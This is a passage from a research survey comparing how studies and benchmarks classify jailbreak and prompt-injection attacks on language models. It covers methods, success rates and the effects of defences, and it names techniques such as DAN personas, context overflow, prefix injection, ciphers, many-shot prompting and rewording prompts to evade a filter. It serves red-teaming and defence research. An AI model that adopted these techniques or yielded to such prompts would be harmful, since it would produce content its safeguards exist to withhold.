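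Because coding sentences by hand is slow, Feng and colleagues tried to automate it with GPT-4. Its labels matched the human ones for 80.26 per cent of 841 sentences from 50 prompts. It did worst on scene introductions, labelling 61 per cent of them correctly and 23 per cent as character descriptions, often because a fictional world without morals implies characters without morals. Human coders face the same ambiguity, and when one team resolves it through discussion, that doesn't settle it for other teams.

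This scheme classifies single sentences by function, so it has no category for techniques such as a cipher that covers the whole request or an argument that builds over a paragraph. Its eight components suit long, persona-based templates because the researchers derived them from such templates.

### Grouping prompts by edit distance

Hand coding becomes laborious with larger collections. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023 and used a four-step automated procedure to group them by text similarity.

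The first step measures how far apart two texts are. Edit distance, in the version named after Vladimir Levenshtein, is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Big" becomes "bug" with one replacement. To turn "big" into "large", one replaces the b with l and the i with a, inserts an r, keeps the g and adds an e, which makes four changes. A program finds the minimum by building up from the beginnings of the two texts. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j of the other, then

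D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or replacement.

The second step turns the distance into a similarity score, so that texts don't look dissimilar just because they are long. A common formula divides the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. "Big" and "bug" then score 0.67, while "big" and "large" score 0.2.

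In the third step, the program links every pair of prompts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Shen and colleagues chose 0.5 after inspecting the distribution of scores, which kept 0.457 per cent of all possible links. In the fourth step, the Louvain algorithm searches the network for communities, meaning groups with many more links inside them than a random network would have. It found 131 communities. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the choice of algorithm affects the count only slightly. A different threshold could change it more.

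Edit distance measures differences in spelling, so it puts "big" much closer to "bug" than to "large", which means nearly the same thing. In the same way, two users who independently invent a character without rules will choose different words, and the program will not link their prompts. If someone copies a 500-word prompt and adds one sentence with a new trick, the program will almost certainly link the copy to the original. Under the formula above, a prompt less than half as long as another can never score over 0.5, even if it is an exact extract. Edit distance therefore groups copies and revisions of a text, and two prompts in the same community may attack the model in different ways.

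Shen and colleagues named the largest communities by hand after reading their prompts. "Basic" contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. "Advanced" combines four strategies: instructions to ignore earlier instructions, a claimed developer mode, deception and compulsory answers. "Toxic" demands profanity, "Opposite" sets up a second role that contradicts the first, and "Virtualization" places the attack inside a fictional world. A single strategy can also appear in several communities. For example, "Dan" is among the ten most characteristic terms in four of the eleven communities they examined closely.

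The researchers examined only the eleven communities with at least nine prompts. They report that 90.84 per cent of the 131 communities had fewer, but that is 119 communities, which leaves twelve, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Prompts from outside the eleven worked nearly as well on GPT-3.5, which suggests that how often people copy a prompt is a poor guide to how well it works. The 129 such prompts tested had an average success rate of 64.4 per cent, against 68.5 per cent for the large communities, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

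Grouping prompts by text similarity works well for tracing how they spread, which was one of the main aims of Shen and colleagues. "Basic" first appeared on Reddit in January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit and Discord groups about a month later. On average, new communities appeared on prompt-sharing websites 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord. Grouping prompts by attack strategy does not show how they spread, because two people can use the same strategy without having seen each other's work.

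### Extracting tactics with a language model

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) takes its prompts from logs of people's conversations with chatbots, not from published jailbreaks. The researchers started with two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the reply. They then ran these prompts through Tulu2-7B, an open model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that drew a response a safety classifier judged harmful.

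The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics, their term for ways of getting a request answered. For every prompt, GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from the rest and listed the tactics, both from the original 35 and new ones, with an excerpt and a reason for each. It also defined each new tactic. The model found 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt.

Many of these were the same tactic under different names, so the researchers compared their definitions. A second model converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers then grouped definitions with a similarity above 0.75, which produced 5,688 clusters. The new tactics include adding a disclaimer before harmful content and presenting harm as humour.

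The figure of 5,688 is hard to interpret. It counts groups of definitions written by GPT-4, so it depends on the size of the sample, how finely the model describes each prompt, and how strictly the threshold merges the descriptions. Clustered separately, the two logs gave 2,526 and 3,903 clusters. Their total is only 13 per cent higher than the combined figure, so most clusters in one log had no close match in the other. Either users invent a very large number of rare tactics or GPT-4 words its definitions differently from prompt to prompt, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

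For the same reason, the comparison with shared prompts is not straightforward. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports 510 clusters in 666 prompts from a DAN collection and concludes that the chat logs contain the richest set of tactics. However, the logs contain about 25 times as many prompts, and the DAN collection has more clusters per prompt. The researchers also ran the extraction on prompts from three safety training sets, which they consider insufficiently adversarial, and GPT-4 still found about two tactics per prompt. GPT-4 may therefore be applying the word "tactic" to ordinary features of a request.

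### How the groupings compare

The table sets out what each team grouped and how.

| Scheme | What the team grouped | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 78 prompts | Three readers | Ten patterns in three types |
| Yu and colleagues | 448 prompts | Three readers, then two coders with a codebook | Ten patterns in four categories, plus hybrids |
| Feng and colleagues | Sentences from Liu's prompts | Three readers | Eight components |
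| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 prompts | Edit distance and network clustering | 131 communities |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 105,438 tactics from 16,854 prompts | GPT-4, then similarity of definitions | 5,688 clusters |

The numbers in the last column measure different things and are not estimates of how many jailbreak techniques exist. Hand coding produces few categories because people have to remember and apply them. These categories are the easiest to explain and to use in a test plan, and a second team can check them by coding the same prompts. They are also the most likely to reflect the coders' expectations, as the eight starting patterns show.

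Grouping prompts by edit distance requires no judgement about meaning, so anyone with the same texts and settings should get much the same communities. But a person has to read the communities to name them, and the names, such as "Opposite" and "Toxic", mix several criteria, including the role given to the model and the language of the reply. Comparing prompts by meaning instead would bring a different problem. When Shen and colleagues compared prompts by embedding, most jailbreak prompts landed near ordinary role-play prompts because their subject matter was similar. WildTeaming reduces this problem by embedding definitions of the tactics instead of the prompts.

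A model can extract tactics from far more text than human readers can, and it can record several tactics per prompt. A sample of its labels needs checking. GPT-4 reached 80 per cent accuracy with only eight sentence types, which gives some idea of the errors to expect when a model can invent new categories. The most sensible way to choose tests is probably to have a model find candidates and people merge them into a short list. Edit distance is then useful for removing near-copies, so that a popular prompt is not counted many times.

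### What shared prompts over-represent

All the collections above passed through several filters before any researcher categorised them, and the first selected for success. People post prompts that they believe work, and Yu and colleagues then removed those that other users had voted down. The WildTeaming sample contains only prompts that got a harmful answer from one lightly trained model. Contest transcripts, such as those that Giarrusso and colleagues coded, also include failed attempts.

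Shared prompts also have to be reusable, since strangers need to insert their own questions. This favours long templates about a character over arguments tailored to one request or conversations that develop over many turns. In the collection by Shen and colleagues, jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), 1.5 times as long as ordinary shared prompts. Prompts in the chat logs don't need to be reusable, but the WildTeaming researchers kept only single-turn conversations, so gradual attacks are missing there as well.

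The people who post jailbreak prompts are mostly casual users. Shen and colleagues found that 632 of the 803 accounts that shared them did so only once. Some of the more committed writers keep their work private. Prompts from the "Anarchy" community took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and its members had explicitly asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. Public collections will therefore include such prompts late or not at all.

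On FlowGPT, where users had to name the model a prompt was for, about 90 per cent of jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64, so its users had little reason to share encoded prompts. This may help explain why none of Liu's ten patterns is a cipher and only about one prompt in that sample relies on translation.

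Prompts from specialists look quite different. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, including people who reported flaws to Anthropic for a reward and testers at the British and American AI safety institutes. Nineteen use ciphers, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and added strings of characters. The set was hand-picked, so its proportions don't represent attacks in general either. Still, the contrast shows that the claim "most jailbreaks are role-play" describes what users posted in 2023.

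The studies' sources overlap, which weakens their agreement as evidence that personas are important. Jailbreak Chat supplied all the prompts for Liu and colleagues, 79 of those in Shen and colleagues' collection, and some of those for Yu and colleagues. Feng and colleagues reused Liu's set. Copying within the collections weakens the evidence further, since each variant of DAN is counted separately.

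*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The jailbreak prompts used to train it and the 100 used to test it were separate, but both sets trace back to one collection called "In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts", apparently the older one from Shen and colleagues. High accuracy on this test would show that the detector recognises the kind of prompt people share online, but would be little evidence that it recognises ciphers or newer attacks.

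### Success rates then and since

The success rates in these studies are for models that are now several years old. By the counts in their tables, Liu and colleagues got prohibited answers in 87 per cent of attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 per cent on GPT-4. These figures include two subjects, political campaigning and government decisions, on which GPT-4 answered every question even without a jailbreak prompt. Excluding those subjects lowers the rates to 83 and 66 per cent. Yu and colleagues counted any reply short of a refusal as a success. Their average rates across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 ranged from 20 per cent for structured response to 29 per cent for hybrids, but rates varied much more within each category than between categories.

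Shen and colleagues give the clearest evidence that such rates go out of date quickly, because they ran the same prompts on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The 55 prompts from the large communities succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time on the March version, 67.1 per cent on the June version and 10.3 per cent on the November version. Plain questions got an answer about 41 per cent of the time on all three, so by November asking directly worked better on average than using one of these jailbreak prompts.

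The November model refused even simple arithmetic questions when they came with one of the prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts' wording. Rewording the prompts raised the average success rate to between 27 and 39 per cent, depending on the method. If Shen and colleagues are right, the safeguard had a weakness similar to that of edit distance, because it recognised familiar text more reliably than the strategy behind it. A tester who used only the published wording would then overestimate how well a model resists role-play.

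More recent measurements suggest that resistance has continued to improve. *JailMeter* (2026) reports tests of 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, with success generally lower on the newer ones. Smaller models sometimes had lower rates than larger ones because they could not follow complicated instructions and gave irrelevant answers, so their lower rates are weak evidence of better safety training. The results are for individual methods and don't provide current success rates for the categories that researchers derived from shared prompts.

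## Schemes built from red-teaming contests and interviews

Unlike collections of shared prompts, contests also record failed attacks, and interviews can reveal steps that don't appear in a prompt's text. Schemes built from these sources depend on the contest's rules or on whom the researchers interviewed.

### HackAPrompt and its 29 techniques

Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, describe a public contest they ran in May and June 2023. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote over 600,000 prompts for three models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google. Each of the ten challenges placed the competitor's text inside an application's instructions, such as those of a translation bot. The competitor had to make the model output a fixed, harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. Under the definitions of Damianakis and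 Psounis, these attacks are prompt injections because they targeted the application's instructions rather than the model's safety training.

The organisers scored each successful prompt by its length in tokens, |p|, and the difficulty of the challenge, d, from 1 to 10:

score = m × d × (L − |p|)

Here m was 2 for attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had seemed the hardest target in early tests, and 1 for the other models. L is 10,000 in the organisers' worked example but 100,000 in their formula. They subtracted the length to encourage short prompts.

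The doubled score worked against that aim. GPT-3.5 Turbo often produced the required phrase and then kept writing, which made the answer invalid. Some competitors prevented this by adding thousands of tokens to the prompt, which left the model room for only a very short reply. Schulhoff and colleagues call this new technique context overflow. With L at 10,000, a 4,000-token attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo earned 12,000 points per unit of difficulty, while even the shortest attack on another model earned less than 10,000. Context overflow therefore suited the contest, but would be little use to someone who wanted a long, detailed answer to a harmful question.

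The rewards also affected which models people attacked. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular because it was the default in the practice interface, but it received 55,854 of the 560,161 practice prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which earned competitors double points, received 276,506, and FlanT5-XXL, which had a separate $2,000 prize, received 227,801. Some competitors also found FlanT5-XXL easier to attack.

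Schulhoff and colleagues list 29 techniques. They started with a literature review that included the schemes of Liu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues. They then merged duplicates, added attacks they had seen in the contest and chose a definition for each technique. They describe the list as data-driven but credit most techniques to earlier work.

The list is not a strict partition. Schulhoff and colleagues call it a "taxonomical ontology" because it also records how techniques are related. One technique can be a kind of another, as typos are a kind of obfuscation, or can contain another, as a "special case" attack contains a simple instruction. The context-ignoring attack, which tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, is a kind of compound instruction and contains a simple one. The list also includes the two failure modes proposed by Wei and colleagues, alongside prefix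 injection, their main example of competing objectives. Schulhoff and colleagues concede that competing objectives may be too broad to be useful, since almost any successful prompt injection could count as one.

Overlapping categories make it harder to say which attacks are common. The researchers gave GPT-4 their definitions and had it classify 1,000 contest prompts. Its labels agreed with their own about 75 per cent of the time. Simple and compound instructions appeared in almost every prompt, so those labels do little to distinguish one prompt from another. The paper's text lists context ignoring as the next most common technique, but the chart's caption lists context continuation, in which the attacker's instruction carries on from the application's own.

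In the practice interface, 7.7 per cent of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2 per cent of those that competitors submitted for scoring. The second figure is higher mainly because people submitted prompts they had already seen work, whereas the first includes every experiment.

### From interviews to strategies

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who write attacks on models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. Some interviewees were professional red-teamers or security researchers, and others attacked models as a hobby. The researchers also asked them to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. *PLOS ONE* published the study in 2025.

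The researchers used grounded theory, which means developing an account from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. They attached 265 short, overlapping tags to more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts of 1,603 minutes of video, then grouped the tags into 16 categories and an uncategorised remainder. To build the scheme of attacks, they reread the 190 passages tagged as strategies and the 134 tagged as tools, sorted the approaches into specific techniques and broader strategies, and checked their descriptions against the passages.

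The scheme has 12 strategies in five categories:

- Language strategies change the wording or the code in which the attacker writes. They include encodings, commands to ignore instructions, and formal or servile phrasing.
- Rhetorical strategies persuade or distract the model, or ask seemingly neutral questions that may bring out bias.
- Possible-worlds strategies describe a setting with different rules, such as an imaginary computer.
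- Fictionalizing strategies use familiar genres, stories and roles.
- Stratagems exploit how the model or its interface works.

Inie and colleagues count 35 techniques within these strategies. There are only 34 different names because "stop sequences" (markers that signal the end of a text) appears under two strategies. Most of the technique names come from the interviewees, while the researchers named the strategies and categories.

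Interviewing people is most clearly useful for learning about stratagems, which include asking the model to regenerate its answer, starting a new session, and changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. None of these requires changing the prompt, so researchers can't observe them from collected prompts alone. Stratagems can also determine whether an attack succeeds, since a prompt that fails once may work on a later attempt.

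Inie and colleagues don't report how common each technique is. They argue that the purpose of such research is to discover what people do, and that a method used by one practitioner is still a way of attacking a model. They mostly give counts in words, such as "few" for two or three people and "many" for seven to thirteen. Their sample would not support precise frequencies anyway, because they selected people who discussed their attacks publicly and were willing to be interviewed.

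The scheme also depends on the researchers' judgement. Two of them tagged the first three interviews together, then invited one of the interviewees to join as a third coder. The first author tagged the last 13 interviews alone. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they don't report how often separate coders agreed.

Inie and colleagues regard the overlap between their categories and those in later papers as confirming their findings. For example, they compare their language strategies to the orthographic techniques of Rao and colleagues, but the two match only partly, because the language category also includes commands to ignore instructions, which Rao and colleagues call semantic. The overlap is also weaker evidence because the interviewees learned from prompts on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and other teams collected prompts from some of the same places. Inie and colleagues call their findings a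 snapshot, and by publication many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models.

### The Rome challenge

The contest run by Giarrusso and colleagues was smaller than HackAPrompt but had more varied goals. Each of the 48 students had one two-hour session to attack Minerva-7B-instruct, a small model developed at their university. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, or about 28 each. That is roughly one every four minutes, so elaborate attacks were unlikely.

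The organisers divided the students into groups and set nine tasks in three areas. In attacks on data, students tried to draw out gender bias, ethnic bias or private information. In attacks on the model, they tried to elicit hallucinations or information that could cause physical or other harm. In attacks on infrastructure, they tried to make the model break an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, reveal a hidden word or disclose parts of the prompt. As in HackAPrompt, the infrastructure tasks tested the developer's instructions more than the model's safety training.

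Giarrusso and colleagues built their scheme from earlier ones and refined it after seeing the students' attacks. It has three levels: families, techniques and, for some techniques, variants. There are seven families:

- Impersonation and fictional scenarios give the model a role, or present the request as part of a story, a game or a harmless activity such as research.
- Privilege escalation claims that the model is in a special mode, or imitates authority, for example by writing in capitals.
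- Persuasion argues, pleads, insists or threatens.
- Cognitive overload and attention misalignment hides the request among other material, splits it up or turns it into a different task.
- Encoding and obfuscation changes the form of the text, including its spelling, script or language.
- Goal conflict gives the model instructions that compete with its safety rules, such as a ban on refusing.
- Data poisoning manipulates the conversation so that an unsafe answer seems to follow from it.

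The researchers note which earlier categories correspond to each family. They condense the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues into broader groups and add repeated instructions, which they take from Rao and colleagues. They also reclassify HackAPrompt's "special" instruction as a form of privilege escalation and its very long prompt as a form of cognitive overload.

Many of these correspondences are only partial. Giarrusso and colleagues equate impersonation with the pretending type in the scheme of Liu and colleagues, but they move one of that type's three patterns, assumed responsibility, to goal conflict. They equate goal conflict with competing objectives, although Wei and colleagues also used that failure mode to explain role-play, which Giarrusso and colleagues put under impersonation. They classify distractor instructions as cognitive overload rather than encoding, although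 Wei and colleagues put them under mismatched generalization. Two cross-references also seem to be mistaken. Giarrusso and colleagues credit attention shifting to Yu and colleagues, though it is a type in Liu's scheme, and they credit character-level encoding to Liu and colleagues, whose scheme has no such pattern.

Giarrusso and colleagues describe the scheme as empirically validated, but they refined and tested the categories on the same conversations, and they don't report how well annotators agreed. The challenge shows that they could label these conversations with the seven families. A stronger test would be to have people who hadn't designed the scheme label a new set of attacks.

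### What "data poisoning" means here

Data poisoning usually means tampering with a model's training data. Schulhoff and colleagues use the term this way when they mention training data poisoning as a threat outside the scope of their contest. Poisoning changes what the model learns, so it can affect anyone who later uses the model.

In the Rome scheme, the attacker changes only the text of the conversation, not the model's parameters, so the effects don't carry over to a new conversation without that text. One technique, incremental poisoning, starts with innocent messages and gradually moves towards the harmful request. Another, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the prompt with examples in which a model complies with harmful requests. A third introduces false facts or biased premises.

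The two kinds of poisoning need different defences. Developers can check training data for tampering before they train a model, but a conversation of this kind exists only once someone is using the model. A reader who compares schemes by category names could confuse this family with training-data poisoning. Inie and colleagues recorded much the same gradual approach under the name "escalating" and classified it as persuasion.

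### Rates by family

In all, 185 of the 1,364 conversations (13.6 per cent) succeeded. The table gives the figures for each label. A conversation can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than these totals.

| Label | Conversations | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
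| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51.0 per cent of conversations. The seven families differ much less in success than in popularity, and several of the success rates are based on only a few successes. Encoding had the lowest success rate, but this may be due more to Minerva than to encoding itself, since a small model may have trouble reading disguised text, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64.

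The family rates also hide differences between techniques. Prefix injection succeeded in 19 of about 61 conversations (31.1 per cent). Without prefix injection, the rate for goal conflict falls from 11.9 to about 9.8 per cent. DAN prompts, which the researchers treat as a mixture of fictional framing and goal conflict, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations.

Giarrusso and colleagues suggest that people combine techniques to make attacks more effective. The family labels provide no evidence that this worked, since successful conversations have an average of 1.78 labels, compared with 1.80 for all conversations. These figures don't count combinations within a family, and some pairs did well. For example, prefix injection with objective juxtaposition (placing a legitimate goal beside a harmful one) succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations.

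Success rates varied by task, which complicates every comparison. About 48 per cent of attempts to break the arbitrary rule in the system prompt succeeded, far above the overall rate. A family that students used often for that task would look more effective than one they used mainly for harder tasks. The MLCommons benchmark reduces this problem by applying each attack to the same requests.

### Conversations outside the seven families

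Giarrusso and colleagues needed two extra labels, including "No technique" for plain requests. They define it as cases where a student succeeded without a strategy, but their table also counts 103 failures under it. They compare its 6.4 per cent success rate with the higher rates for the families and conclude that techniques significantly increase success. The comparison is suggestive, but students chose when to ask plainly and may have done so more often on some tasks than on others.

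"Automatic attacks" covers conversations that relied mainly on published strings or templates, since students had no time to run a search themselves. In the extended version of their paper, Giarrusso and colleagues sort automated methods by how they generate prompts. Some optimise a prompt using feedback, and some have another language model revise failed attempts. Others use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter prompts and keep the best. A method that uses another language model could write a persuasive story, which would fit the existing families. The extra label is therefore useful mainly for prompts whose wording doesn't reveal a recognisable strategy.

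Even those prompts could fit into the scheme. The encoding family includes "lexical techniques", which the researchers define as short phrases or tokens that trigger unsafe behaviour, including ones found by optimisation. Used alone, lexical techniques appeared in 41 conversations and succeeded in 12. Automatic attacks also had 12 successes, and the paper doesn't explain whether these are the same conversations. If they are different, lexical techniques account for 12 of the encoding family's 13 successes, and the other 98 conversations in that family had only one. The success rate for ciphers, misspellings and translation would then be even lower than the family's already low rate.

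The seven families cover only strategies that a reader can recognise in the text. They can't classify attacks whose text shows no strategy, which had the highest success rate in the challenge, or plain requests that succeed because the model's safety training is weak.

### Contest attempts and attacks in use

Impersonation or fictional scenarios appeared in about half of the Rome conversations, whereas Liu and colleagues found pretending, the closest type in their scheme, in 97 per cent of the prompts they collected online. Neither figure measures how often attackers use these disguises, because the students tried many quick attacks on nine assigned tasks, and the online prompts were long templates that people thought worth posting.

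Contests also count attempts instead of attackers. HackAPrompt's practice data are anonymous and include repeated entries, so a few persistent teams could make a technique look widespread. In Rome, the researchers counted "branches" of conversations, some of which may share the same opening. In such cases, the number of participants who used a technique is more informative. Of the 48 students, 36 presented a request as harmless, more than used any other technique, and it was the only technique that contributed to at least one success on every task.

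To measure how common an attack is in use, researchers would need a representative sample of conversations from a deployed system, including failed attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* uses chat logs, which come closer to this than a contest does, but it keeps only prompts that got a harmful answer from one model. Contests and interviews are better for finding techniques that a scheme should include than for deciding how much weight each should get in a test.

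### Giving the scheme to a detector

Giarrusso and colleagues tested detection on 91 successful conversations. GPT-5 detected 78.0 per cent of them when given their scheme, up from 65.9 per cent without it. They showed GPT-5 only the user's messages, and they left out the infrastructure tasks because it was hard to judge whether the user meant harm. Detection improved most for attempts to cause hallucinations and changed little for requests about non-physical harm.

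In a second test on the same conversations, the researchers asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques after reading everything except the model's final answer. They measured recall, the share of their own labels that GPT-5 also gave. With the scheme, average recall rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for families, from 0.14 to 0.20 for techniques and from 0.17 to 0.23 for variants.

Part of this improvement may come from vocabulary. Without the scheme, GPT-5 described techniques in its own words, and the researchers had to match each description to the nearest category. With the scheme, it could use the expected names. The low recall could reflect GPT-5's mistakes, unclear boundaries between categories or errors in the human labels, and these can't be separated without a measure of agreement between human annotators. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, which Giarrusso and colleagues consider less serious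 than missed attacks. But when a detector screens ordinary users, false alarms mean blocking harmless conversations.

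## How automated red-teaming benchmarks group attacks

Benchmarks run every attack on the same requests under the same conditions, so their success rates are easier to compare than those from contests. The results still depend on what each benchmark counts as one attack. Some count each published attack program, some group these programs into families, and others count each kind of change to a request's wording.

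### Listing attacks by method name

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wanted to make automated attacks comparable. They found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, and few attacks had been through the same one. Even the number of tokens that the target model wrote could change the measured success rate by up to 30 per cent. HarmBench therefore fixes the response length at 512 tokens, along with the list of harmful requests (which it calls behaviours) and the classifier that judges the responses. It defines the attack success rate as

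ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here g is the attack method, y is the behaviour it is meant to elicit, and f is the target model. The method produces N prompts, x_1 to x_N, and the target answers each with T tokens. The classifier c returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Each score is therefore for one combination of method, behaviour and model, and doesn't show what kind of prompt the method produced.

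HarmBench compares 18 methods from 12 papers. Fifteen work on text and three on images, and a plain request serves as a baseline. The list separates search programs in detail and groups everything else broadly. GCG, a gradient search that adds a string of characters to the request, has three entries for its variants. "Human Jailbreaks" is a single entry, although the schemes built from online prompts divide such prompts into ten or more patterns. Zeng and colleagues distinguished 40 persuasion techniques, but their attack is also one entry.

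HarmBench sorts behaviours, rather than attacks, into categories. Seven "semantic" categories describe the subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and four "functional" categories describe the form of the task: standard, copyright, contextual and multimodal. A contextual behaviour comes with background text that the request refers to, such as a profile of a voter whom a misleading email should persuade. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes these behaviours as embedding harmful intent in a realistic narrative or personal context, which makes the background sound like a way to disguise the request. In HarmBench the background is part of the request, and its purpose is to make the task hard to complete with a search engine. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual behaviours, but this result compares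 types of request rather than types of attack.

A defence experiment shows why it matters what the prompts look like. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to refuse prompts that GCG kept updating during the training. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent against Llama 2 7B, a strongly safety-trained model from Meta. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. The researchers attribute this to the methods being "dissimilar" to GCG. That explanation is plausible, but supporting it requires comparing the prompts themselves, which can't be done from a list of method names.

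*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, with 100 behaviours in ten harm categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, to check that a model or defence doesn't refuse everything. The target model always picks the most likely next token and writes 150 tokens by default, far fewer than in HarmBench. The judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the majority of three human experts on 90.7 per cent of 300 examples.

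People who submit an attack to JailbreakBench give its name, settings and threat model, which states what access the attacker has. The options are black-box, white-box and transfer, where the attacker finds a prompt on one model and uses it on another. The leaderboard also labels an attack "logprob access" if it reads the probabilities the target assigns to possible next tokens. Attackers may not change the system prompt or write the opening words of the model's answer, so the benchmark leaves out a form of attack that Peláez-González and colleagues put in its own category.

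The table shows the percentage of the 100 behaviours for which each attack succeeded in the first JailbreakBench tests.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The Jailbreak Chat row covers only one template, AIM, which was the most popular on that website, so it doesn't show that hand-written prompts in general had stopped working on GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked AIM because it was so well known. They tested the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, on which Shen and colleagues also found that most shared prompts had stopped working. The most successful attack in the table is also partly hand-written, because its inventors refined a template by hand before a program searched for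 additions to it. The "hand-written" and "automated" categories therefore overlap.

JailbreakBench's tests of defences separate the attacks by the text of the prompt rather than by the attacker's access. One defence, a perplexity filter, blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. On Vicuna, an open model, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 80 to 3 per cent because GCG's prompts contain an unreadable string. It left the other three attacks within one point of their earlier rates. JailbreakBench publishes the prompts, the responses and the judge's decisions, so other researchers could label the prompts by technique.

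### Grouping methods into families

*JailbreakRadar*, which Chu, Liu and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, tests 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions from 16 harm categories. It first separates attacks that change the question from those that don't, then groups the ones that do by how they produce the new prompt. Only one attack leaves the question unchanged. It changes the settings that control how the target model picks its words, and it forms its own group.

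The table lists the six groups. The paper reports rates for individual attacks, so the averages here come from those rates. The averages cover the five open models on which all 17 attacks ran, because five of the attacks did not apply to the other models.

| Group | Attacks | What the name refers to | Average success | Range of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 3 | Who wrote the prompt | 38% | 35–41% |
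| Obfuscation-based | 4 | The form of the text | 21% | 6–52% |
| Heuristic-based | 3 | The search algorithm | 69% | 53–85% |
| Feedback-based | 4 | The information guiding the search | 53% | 45–57% |
| Fine-tuning-based | 2 | How the attacker prepared the model that writes the prompts | 37% | 34–39% |
| Generation-parameter-based | 1 | The target's settings | 68% | – |

Plain questions got unsafe answers 40 per cent of the time on the same models, so three of the attack groups did worse than asking directly. The rate for plain questions is high partly because the question set includes subjects that most models discuss freely. Across all nine models, plain questions got unsafe answers 3 per cent of the time for illegal activities and 94 per cent of the time for undisclosed use of AI.

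The result for generation parameters is also hard to compare with the others, because that attack tries 50 settings for each question and counts as successful if any of the 50 responses is unsafe. A fixed template, such as AIM, gets one response per question.

The heuristic and feedback groups overlap. Heuristic attacks use methods such as random search and genetic algorithms, which must score candidate prompts to keep the better ones. The definition of feedback-based attacks includes those that use "jailbreak scores", so it could cover these too. The random-search attack from JailbreakBench, listed here as LAA, is in the heuristic group even though it uses the target's probabilities as a guide. The clearest difference is that all three heuristic attacks start from existing jailbreak prompts, or seeds, and none of the four feedback attacks does.

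Obfuscation attacks have the widest range of success rates of any group. Base64 succeeded 6 per cent of the time on the five open models, and DrAttack, which hides a request behind harmless-looking synonyms, succeeded 52 per cent of the time. Attacks that use Base64 or Zulu succeeded much more often on GPT-4, which could read both. The group also includes an attack that combines Base64 with prefix and style injection, so the label describes only one of its three techniques.

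Chu and colleagues then tested all the attacks except the one on generation parameters against eight defences. With all eight in place, success rates across the nine models fell to zero for the human-based and heuristic attacks and for MasterKey, the one fine-tuning attack that starts from seeds. DrAttack still succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and the feedback attacks TAP, COLD and PAIR between 16 and 19 per cent. The researchers conclude that prompts derived from a fixed set of seeds are easy to recognise because they resemble one another, and they recommend prioritising attacks that need no seeds.

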